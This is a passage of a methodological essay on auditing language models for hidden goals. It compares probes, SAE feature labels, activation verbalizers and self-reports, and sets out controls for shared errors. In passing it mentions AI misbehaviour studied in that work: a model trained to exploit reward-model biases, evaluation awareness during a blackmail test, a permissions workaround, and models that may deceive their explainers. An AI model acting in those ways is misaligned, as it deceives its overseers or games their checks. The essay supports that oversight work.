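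This shows that an explainer can use information in the direction, and that a model similar to the target uses it better. It is less clear that the explainer has to be the target itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with nearly the same activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Belinda Li argues in *Introspective Interpretability* that a model has privileged access to itself only if it explains itself better than another model given the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The tie with Llama-3-8B counts against privileged access on a strict reading of that standard, but the result is still good evidence that matching activations helps.

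The advantage also varies by task. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to predict how an answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. Qwen predicted the Llama model's results correctly 33.1 percent of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly only 18.2 percent of the time. In another experiment, the explainer predicted the effect of replacing an activation. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0 percent of the time, and 59.9 percent when the researchers withheld the activation, so most of the score came from the rest of the question. An audit that cites a trained explainer should include this control.

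A further problem, Belinda Li points out, is that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so labels that were correct at the start can become false. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this to test whether explanations merely copy their labels. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded how its answer changed without the hint. They then trained it to predict those changes, using the original records as fixed labels. They also penalized it for drifting from its original answers, but some answers still drifted.

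On held-out questions where the original record and the new behaviour disagreed, the explanation matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 percent for decisions to refuse requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original records better than they fitted the current behaviour. With the penalty, internal changes that shifted the model's answer on the hint task also tended to shift its explanation (r = 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty). A second model trained on the first model's new behaviour explained that behaviour less accurately than the first model did, so the new behaviour had not simply become easier to predict.

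Guo and colleagues also replaced a share of the correct labels with random wrong answers. The model still explained its own behaviour best with 30 percent of the labels wrong, but the explanations collapsed at 40 percent. In another experiment, they used labels from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the Llama labels were wrong about Qwen more often than the 40 percent at which random errors made the explanations collapse. The researchers say their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete.

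This is strong evidence that training on labels doesn't have to produce copying. However, it concerns predictions about answers, which anyone can check by removing the hint and asking again. A description such as "wants a high score" has no equally simple check. The model might also make its predictions by working out what it would answer, without describing an activation. Each model trained on one narrow task, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether such explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive.

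### A provenance table for a worked audit

In this invented example, a team audits an open model on the expense task and collects five readings, all of which mention grading. Each row of the table follows a method described here.

| Reading | Who chose the concept | Examples behind it | Source of the words | Overlap with other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader probe | The team | 200 pairs of prompts, with and without a mention of grading | The team's name for the probe | Same pairs as the SAE feature |
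| SAE feature "grading criteria" | The team, by picking the feature that best separates the pairs | The pairs for selection; top texts from a general collection for the label | Neuronpedia label | Same pairs as the probe; same source of labels as the explainer |
| Trained feature explainer: "standards for marking work" | The team, by giving it the chosen feature | Other features in the dictionary | Neuronpedia labels | Learned to write labels like the feature's |
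| Activation verbalizer: "the grader is probably lenient" | Nobody in advance | General text | Claude summaries, then reconstruction training | No direct link, unless Claude also wrote the labels |
| Self-report: "I wondered how strict the marking would be" | The team, in its question | None | The question and the model's ordinary training | The team's hypothesis |

The team's five readings agree, but they amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. The probe and the feature largely repeat one contrast between prompts. The explainer would probably have matched the feature label whatever the model's goal, so that match has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The self-report is hard to count as evidence because the team's question had already mentioned grading. The comparison worth reporting is between the probe or feature and the verbalizer's text, which mentioned a grader without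 being asked about one.

Some of the overlap is easy to remove. A second person could write new pairs for choosing the feature, without seeing the probe's pairs. The team could ask the model an open question, such as what it paid attention to during the task. The team could also retrain the explainer after deleting every label about grading, tests or scores from its training data. If the new explainer still describes the feature in terms of marking, those labels weren't necessary for that description.

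### Training on altered labels

The table shows where a reading's words could have come from. To test whether they came from there, the team can train the explainer on deliberately altered labels and check whether the same alterations appear in its explanations of features left out of its training.

Pepper and colleagues ran a version of this test that changed only the format, training an adapter on labels written all in capitals. When they inserted the feature's direction weakly, so that b dominated, every description came out in capitals. At the highest strength, only 1.4 percent did. The descriptions were 60.7 percent accurate, compared with 61.8 percent for an adapter trained on normal labels. The adapter took its style from the labels and much of its subject matter from the feature.

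To test a goal reading, the team has to alter labels that concern the goal. It could prepare two sets of labels that differ only for the features whose top texts are about grading. All of these features are labeled "text about grading" in one set and "the assistant wants a high grade" in the other. The team then trains one explainer on each set and runs both on the same held-out features and on activations from the expense audit. Suppose a wish for high marks appears in 5 of 100 descriptions from the first explainer and 85 of 100 from the second. The inputs were identical, so the labels caused the difference, and the team can't use that wording as evidence of a goal. If the two rates are close, the wording probably comes from somewhere else.

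A cruder alteration tests the topic by replacing the grading features' labels with labels about cooking. An adapter with only α and b should have trouble learning this swap because it treats every direction the same way, but a fully fine-tuned explainer has millions of parameters and could learn it easily. If it does, its descriptions follow the labels even where the labels contradict the feature, so a match with the original labels is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

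The alterations have to be consistent, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. Pepper and colleagues use this to explain why an adapter can outperform the labels it was trained on. Guo and colleagues used random wrong answers, which also test robustness to random errors. But a labelling model that describes every text about grading as a desire for good grades makes the same mistake each time, and more examples would only train the explainer to repeat it.

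## Checking for errors shared through the text, the activations and the labelling model

Even if the audit team removes every overlap in its provenance table, so that the readings no longer depend on one another, they still come from one model working through one expense audit. They could all reflect the topic of the passage or a fault in the same activation. Similar language models may have written or judged the words, and the audited model may tend to describe its behaviour in a certain way.

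### Describing the passage instead of the model

An expense task with overlapping rules and an exact right answer looks like a test. The prompt never mentions a grader, but anyone reading it could guess that something will grade the result. A probe, a feature and a verbalizer could all detect this resemblance to a test, regardless of how, or whether, the model uses it.

A verbalizer can share errors that come from the transcript even though it never sees the transcript, because the activations can carry the same content. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without fine-tuning it, while LIT fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The questions were factual, such as which currency a country uses. LIT averaged 64 percent correct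 on a Llama model and 61 percent on a Ministral one. The same two models scored 64 and 68 percent when they saw only the original text and the question. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from all the activations at one layer. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks.

Newer verbalizers read a single activation, which makes the text harder to recover, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs sometimes reproduces the passage word for word. They add that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all their tests of what the descriptions reveal. Those tests can therefore show that a verbalizer improves during training, but not that its descriptions contain anything a careful reader of the prompt would miss.

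Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each of the verbalizer's descriptions and compare them with the passage. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the passage, like the king in the one about a dynasty. Deleting a related false claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting an unrelated one did, although the effect was noisy. Training for reconstruction may therefore reward false claims that fit the theme. In an expense audit, for example, "the grader is probably lenient" could be such a claim.

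Self-reports have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a model is given examples of labels computed from its own activations, then predicts the label for a new input. In one of them, the label shows how strongly the model's layers favour a known fact (Paris is the capital of France) or a false alternative from the prompt (Rome). Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings (the fixed vectors that represent words before the model processes them) of only two names from each question. On labels from Gemma 3 27B, one classifier was right 57 percent of the time for the known fact and 50 percent for the alternative, while the model was right 48 and 42 percent of the time. On Llama 3 70B, the classifiers and the model did about equally well.

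The comparison was somewhat uneven because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. It shows that the input contained enough information to predict the labels, but not that the models used that information.

To check for this problem, the audit team can add a text-only reader, a separate language model that writes a description in the verbalizer's format. It receives the transcript only up to the token the activation came from, because the activation can't contain later text. A judge then scores both descriptions without knowing which is which. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a grader in 30 of 100 audits and the text-only reader does so in 25. Most of the verbalizer's mentions could then have come from the text. If the reader mentions a grader in only 2, the text is a much poorer explanation.

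A match makes the verbalizer's words weak evidence either way, because the verbalizer might have produced them even if the model hadn't drawn the same conclusion. A match doesn't refute the goal reading, though, since the model read the same prompt and may have drawn that conclusion too. A very capable reader makes the test stricter, because it may infer things the model missed.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases would probably pass this test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each involving a different language, the verbalizer's text mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, "Russian" came up before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink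 to champagne. They later found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They didn't run a text-only reader, but one probably couldn't have guessed all five languages. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can report information that isn't in the passage, though here it reported a belief about the user rather than a goal.

### Random labels and random networks

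A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from its training examples, even if the model does not represent the concept in any useful way. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

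If a grader probe scores 95 percent on its real task and 90 percent on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the probe could probably have learned almost anything. A control score of 60 percent would be more convincing. A probe made by subtracting two averages has little capacity to memorise, so it would probably pass this check, but it could still be detecting exam vocabulary, which is a real pattern in the text.

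Singh and colleagues applied a related check to self-reports. In the original experiment, researchers trained a probe to separate sentences that describe ethical violations from harmless ones, and Llama models learned from examples to predict the probe's output. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it defined an arbitrary direction in activation space. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. Their earlier success therefore probably came from recognising ethical violations in the text. The result is weaker evidence that the models have no access to their activations, because a meaningless direction may be harder to learn from a few examples.

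The equivalent check for SAE labels uses an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. One version had all its weights replaced with random numbers, another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a baseline, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

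They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama-3.1-70B labelled them from the texts that activated them most. The same Llama model then used each label to judge which marked words in other passages activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the largest model they tested, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise baseline stayed near chance. Randomised versions of the smaller models scored relatively low.

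This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can give that word its own feature. The labelling model then gets texts that all contain the word and writes a sensible description, which correctly predicts new activations. Each step works as intended, even though the network's layers have learned nothing. In the version that kept only its embeddings, one feature activated on the word "tasks", and its label described nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". An auditor could easily take that label as a sign that the model represents its own duties.

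Heap and colleagues also found that SAE features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words than features in the randomised versions, which mostly responded to one word or a few. Some of these broader features still had labels that predicted their activations well. The audit team could therefore check whether its "grading criteria" feature activates on passages that imply marking without using the usual words. It could also look for a similar feature in a randomised copy of the model. If it finds an equally convincing one, the original label is evidence of little beyond the vocabulary of the texts.

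### Faults in a shared activation

A probe, an SAE and a verbalizer often read the same activation, so a fault in it can affect all three. Suppose an earlier message mentioned a school exam, and the model carried some of that information forward to the token where it handles the receipts. This adds an unwanted component δ to the activation h. The probe's score changes from w·h to w·h + w·δ, and the input to feature i changes by eᵢ·δ. If w and eᵢ both detect grading, they probably point in similar directions, so both readings will tend to rise. The verbalizer may also mention an exam.

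Readings can also agree because they miss the same signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a test model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. A verbalizer trained just before the midpoint of the network mentioned reward models. Verbalizers trained two thirds of the way through did not, although they often named particular biases. Earlier researchers had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. A team that used both methods only at the later layer would see them agree, though both would have missed the connection to reward models. Anthropic also placed the SAE for Mythos Preview two thirds of the way through that model.

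The choice of token also matters. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote openly that the situation might be an evaluation. The verbalizer's descriptions showed this awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own writing did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand tokens, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement showed no awareness of an evaluation. If a probe and a feature had also failed to detect it at those tokens, their agreement would have been poor evidence that the model had no suspicion.

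The obvious control is to take readings at other layers and tokens, which the team should choose before seeing any results. Nearby layers have similar activations, because each layer adds to the activation it receives and passes most of it on. Comparing a layer near the middle of the network with one two thirds of the way through would be more informative. If the probe detects grading at one of these layers and the verbalizer detects it at the other, a fault present at only one layer can't explain both results. Both could still reflect an error that persists through the network, such as the leftover exam message.

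### Language models that make the same mistakes

An audit may use a labelling model to write the probe's example texts, the feature labels, or the summaries that start a verbalizer's training, and to judge whether the finished readings agree. Using a different model for each job helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the larger set, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. But their regression implies that two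 models of average accuracy with neither in common would still agree about 40 percent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

A model used as a judge can also favour models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models with how similar each model's answers were to the judge's own. Their similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa and corrects for the agreement that two models' accuracy alone would produce. Every judge gave higher scores to more similar models, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model above Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model was more accurate. In an interpretability audit, a judge might favour a verbalizer's description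 because it resembles what the judge would have written.

More recent results suggest that a change of developer is not enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers, and measured how their errors correlated. They converted the average correlation ρ between n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

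n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group of ten judges came from five open models, each prompted in two styles. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The table compares some of the groups they tested on the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
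| Open models, one prompt style | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models from different companies were the most accurate group of judges and had the most strongly correlated errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by the open models, barely changed this correlation, so hard questions don't seem to explain most of it. Errors were much less correlated between a frontier model and an open one, at 0.07. For the audit, a weaker model from another family may therefore be a more useful second judge than another frontier model, even though it will make more mistakes.

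Using a different kind of automatic judge may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models' errors were also correlated with those of language models. Possible causes included literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to tell these apart.

These studies all measured answers and judgements, not the labels of SAE features. Errors in labels are probably correlated too, since writing a label also depends on how a language model reads ambiguous text. But the correlation could be higher or lower than 0.56, so the audit team can't use that figure as an estimate for its own labels.

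The team should use a labelling model and a judge from different model families, and then have people check some of the results without seeing the models' verdicts. The checked results should include cases where the models agree, because a shared error produces agreement. If the models are all wrong in 5 percent of the cases on which they agree, a random sample of 60 such cases will contain about three errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 5 percent. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes the judges share.

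### The model's habits of description

The target model writes the self-reports, and an activation verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target. If training has taught the target to describe itself in a certain way, the verbalizer may inherit that tendency. A feature label is less likely to reflect it, unless a related model wrote the label.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that verbalizers can rely on their own knowledge when they are supposed to report another model's. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries and foods. Verbalizers that hadn't read the biographies got every attribute wrong. In another version, they shuffled real attributes so that these no longer fitted the associations suggested by the names. The verbalizers' answers matched those associations better than they matched what the target had learned.

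The researchers then reversed the first setup, giving the biographies to the verbalizer and not to the target. The verbalizer produced "correct" attributes between 12 and 50 percent of the time, even though the target had never learned them. Some were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was scored as correct if any one of its many outputs was right. But faithful translation of the activations would not explain these answers. In the same way, a verbalizer copied from Claude could report what Claude would typically think about in an expense audit.

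These experiments concern facts about people, so they don't show that models describe their own aims too favourably. That could plausibly happen if training rewards a model for presenting itself as careful and helpful, because a verbalizer copied from that model starts with the same vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that reconstruction training may counteract this, because it rewards a description for capturing the activation, even where the model itself would have been dishonest.

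That may help, but the reconstructor also starts as a copy of the model. It could learn to rebuild the same activation from "the right call" as from "a way round the check", and then the kinder wording would not make the reconstruction any worse. The verbalizer's favourable account of Mythos Preview's permissions workaround may have been accurate or an example of this habit.

One control is to train a second verbalizer, starting from a version of the model that had different later training. A verbalizer from an unrelated family would be a cleaner test, but it may work badly. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it was 0 to 20 percent accurate, compared with 41 to 84 percent for a Llama verbalizer. A closely related model is more promising, since Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

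The team can also run the verbalizer on activations from a passage in which another assistant uses the same workaround. If the verbalizer's output describes that assistant as evasive but the target model as legitimate, the wording depends on who is acting. This would suggest bias but not prove it, because the target model may represent the two cases differently.

### Injecting a concept that the text lacks

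The text-only reader estimates how much of a reading could come from the passage. Another approach is to add something to the activations that isn't in the passage. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to test self-reports from Claude models.

Lindsey made a vector for a word's concept by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to its activations. The word wasn't in the prompt, so a text-only reader could only guess it. The model could also have worked out the concept from its own answer, so Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

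Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Production versions of the Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. These results are good evidence that some self-reports depend on more than the text, but they are narrow. The model failed on most trials, and when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

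The audit team could test its other readings in the same way, by injecting a vector for grading while the model summarises a recipe and checking whether the feature and the verbalizer respond. The vector should not come from the probe's own examples. That would make the test circular, because adding a multiple αw of the probe direction w raises the probe's score by α(w·w), whatever w represents. A successful test would show that the readings respond to the concept even when it is absent from the text. The readings would still not be independent, because they would all come from the same altered activation.

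In Lindsey's comparison of model versions, later training seemed to affect how readily a model said it had noticed something. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty, often reported injections that had not happened. Models with no later training also had a fairly high rate of false alarms, and none of them did better than chance overall. A change in a model's self-reports therefore need not reflect a change in its other processing.

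Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections specifically. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported an injection on these trials too. When manipulated text was added as a third choice, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection. The models may have noticed that something was odd without being able to tell whether it was in the prompt or the activations. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models. In a different experiment, Lindsey found that the Claude models could often name an injected word and also copy out an unrelated sentence from the prompt, so they may be better at telling injections from text.

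A model that detects an injection may still fail to identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 percent of coherent trials and Llama on 31.7 percent. Their highest rates of naming the right concept were 13.9 and 12.9 percent, respectively. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, although Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50.

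The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and 21.3 percent of Llama's. In both models, the guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, and for Qwen this held even when "apple" was excluded. This shows that a model can give a default answer when it can't identify the correct one, although a preference for pleasant words is not the same as a favourable account of its own aims.

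Three further experiments suggest that detecting and naming are separate processes:

- When the researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, naming improved more than detection did. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers.
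- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers tested.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, and name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection biases their output towards it. Lindsey offers a similar explanation for correct naming. But Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so detection may depend somewhat on content.

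The detection itself is open to doubt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where its answers distinguished the two, it answered that it felt it had hands on 29 percent of trials at one injection strength. The rate of "yes" answers to the question about its own injection was higher, so some sensitivity remains after allowing for a tendency to say yes. A "no" can also be misleading. When the models answered that there had been no injection, the preference for "yes" over "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as strong as it was without one, but the later layers suppressed it.

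These experiments used artificial injections, and Lederman and Mahowald note that other kinds of self-knowledge may work differently. The results still give the audit team a reason to assess the parts of a self-report separately. If the model says that it noticed something unusual and that the unusual thing was about being graded, the first claim could reflect a real signal while the second is a guess. That guess is easy to make in an expense audit, so agreement with the grader probe on the topic would add little evidence.

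## Testing whether the readings tell concepts apart

An injection test can show that a probe, a feature and a verbalizer all respond to grading, but all three might respond just as strongly to praise or to a wish for the user's approval. In most tasks, a model whose goal is a high score behaves like one whose goal is to please people. They differ in cases that matter for safety, since the first might cheat an automatic scorer that nobody watches, while the second might flatter a user. A team that claims to have found one of these goals therefore has to show that its readings distinguish that goal from the other. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations, for this kind of problem.

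### Building a matrix

Suppose the audit team collects 200 transcripts of varied tasks and takes six readings of each. The readings cover two concepts, seeking reward (a high score from whatever grades the work) and seeking approval (a person's good opinion). For each concept, the team trains a linear probe, picks an SAE feature, and has a judge score the verbalizer's text from 0 to 10. Each reading gives one number per transcript, so the team can correlate any two readings across the transcripts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

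| | Probe: reward | Probe: approval | Feature: reward | Feature: approval | Verbalizer: reward | Verbalizer: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: reward | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: approval | 0.60 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Feature: reward | **0.45** | 0.40 | (0.70) | | | |
| Feature: approval | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.60 | (0.70) | | |
| Verbalizer: reward | **0.45** | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
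| Verbalizer: approval | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The bold cells compare two methods' readings of the same concept. The cells with 0.60 compare one method's readings of two concepts, and the cells with 0.40 compare readings that differ in both concept and method. The bracketed values on the diagonal are each reading's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of the same reading.

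The bold cells would look convincing on their own. Every pair of the three methods correlates at 0.45 on reward seeking. With 200 transcripts, two unrelated readings would rarely correlate above 0.14, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the agreement.

### What the other cells take away

The reward probe correlates at 0.45 with the reward feature and at 0.40 with the approval feature, which means it shares 20 percent of its variance with the first and 16 percent with the second. Most of the agreement between the reward probe and the reward feature is therefore not specific to reward.

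The cells with 0.60 are a bigger problem, because two probes for different concepts correlate more strongly than a probe and a feature for the same concept. Campbell and Fiske wanted same-concept correlations to be clearly above zero, above the correlations between different concepts measured by different methods, and above the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method. This matrix meets the first condition, barely meets the second and fails the third.

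A simple model shows how much is left. Suppose each score is the sum of a part due to the concept, a part due to the method, and noise:

score = a × concept + b × method + noise

The concept and method parts each have a variance of 1, the two concepts correlate at φ, and nothing else is correlated. The three kinds of cell are then:

- same concept, different methods: a² = 0.45
- different concepts, different methods: a²φ = 0.40
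- different concepts, same method: a²φ + b² = 0.60

Solving these gives φ = 0.89 and b² = 0.20. About 40 percent of each reading's variance comes from what reward seeking and approval seeking have in common, and 20 percent from the method. Only 5 percent (0.45 − 0.40) is specific to the concept the reading is named after.

The model assumes that different methods make unrelated errors, which is doubtful when they read the same activation from the same text. But if all six readings rise whenever a task resembles a test, that shared rise increases the 0.45 and the 0.40 by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than either number. Taking the difference still doesn't remove errors that affect only one concept. If the examples used to build the reward probe and the label of the reward feature both rely on exam vocabulary, the resulting agreement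 will remain after the subtraction.

A gap of 0.05 is also hard to distinguish from zero. With 200 transcripts, the standard test for two correlations that share a reading gives t ≈ 0.9 for a single pair of cells, well short of significance. The team would need about 1,000 transcripts for a gap this small to be significant, although averaging over several cells would reduce that number.

The readings might still be accurate. Perhaps models that seek reward usually seek approval too, in which case the correlation of 0.89 between the concepts is real. The matrix alone can't rule this out, so the team should choose transcripts in which the two motives vary independently. It could run the same tasks in four versions, with or without an automatic scorer and with or without a user who will react to the answer. If the model responds to these two changes separately, good readings should show different-concept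 correlations close to zero, while same-concept correlations stay high. Different-concept correlations that stay near 0.40 would suggest that the readings can't separate the two motives. This design varies the opportunity to pursue each goal, so a null result could also mean that the model has neither goal.

The same problem affects AI benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) correlated the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, later setting aside eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as strongly as with one another. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When formats were distinguished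 only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. An audit that has a judge score its verbalizer's text could easily have the same problem.

Some benchmarks did pass. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at avoiding needless refusals, and the two kinds of benchmark were clearly distinguishable. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap among capability benchmarks may partly reflect a general ability that makes some models better at everything. Similarly, readings of two goals could overlap because the goals really do go together.

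### Filling in the diagonal

It is easy to overstate the reliability of readings of a model's activations. A fixed probe gives a fixed transcript the same score every time, so the reliability of 1.00 from running it twice is uninformative. A useful repeat has to redo the arbitrary parts of the method. This means writing new example pairs for a probe, sampling another description for a verbalizer (and ideally training another verbalizer), and retraining the SAE for an SAE feature.

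In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar instability in three language models and several SAE designs, although some designs were more stable than others.

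This matters for a claim that depends on one feature. A team might find a feature labelled "seeks reward" in one SAE and nothing like it in a second. The first feature could still be meaningful, because the second SAE might have divided the same information among several features, but the team would have to explain why its conclusion depends on a random seed. The 30 percent figure is the share of features with a match, so the team can't enter it on the diagonal as a reliability. To calculate a reliability, the team would choose a feature from the second SAE by the same rule as before, then correlate the two features' strengths over the 200 transcripts.

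Reliability limits how high the other correlations can go. Two readings with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.70 can't be expected to correlate at more than √(0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.79, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Dividing by this ceiling corrects for unreliability and raises the probe–feature correlation from 0.45 to 0.57 and the different-concept correlation from 0.40 to 0.50. The ratio between them is still 0.89. Unreliability can therefore explain why the readings agree weakly, but not why they agree almost as well across different concepts.

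### Self-ratings and probes in eight open models

The most complete real example so far compares self-reports with probes for emotion-like states. In the first version of *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, from March, Martorell (2026) had small models rate their own state during conversations and compared the ratings with probe scores. For a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, rank correlations for the four states ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track such states, alongside methods that read activations.

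A later revision, by Martorell and Bianchi, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. They tested eight LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on four concepts: wellbeing (happy or sad), interest, focus and impulsivity. This gave 32 combinations of model and concept. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics from sourdough baking to a rejected job application.

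After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was right now on a scale from 0 to 9. Since the original never contained the question, it couldn't affect later turns. They didn't simply record the digit the model wrote, because models tend to repeat a few favourites. They averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability p(i) that the model gave each one:

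rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

In one conversation about moving house, for example, the model answered 5 and the weighted rating was 5.29.

To build the probes, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under contrasting instructions, such as to be happy or sad, and compared the average activations. These probes seem reasonably good. When the researchers steered a model along them, an outside language model usually identified correctly which answer was happier or more focused (median accuracy 82 percent). When they told a model to respond in, say, the happiest or saddest way possible during a conversation, the probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 cases, and significantly in 31.

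#### Asking changes the state

Martorell and Bianchi read each probe both before and after the rating question. They averaged the first reading over the response the model had just given and took the second at the token where the model began its answer. They then measured how much of the variation in ratings within a conversation the probe could explain, after allowing for steady drift over the turns.

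The probe explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variance before the question and 13.6 percent after it. These averages include only the cases with a significant positive association (13 of 32 before the question and 19 of 32 after it). Across all 32 cases, the averages were 1.0 and 8.4 percent. The rating therefore provides very little information about the model's state before the question.

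One reason is that asking the model a question changes its internal state considerably. The probe score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to readings from the start of the next ordinary response. The topic of the question hardly mattered, since asking how long or how formal the last response was shifted the scores by a similar amount and, on average, in the same direction. All the questions used the same template, which required an answer containing only a number, so the shift may come mostly from that requirement.

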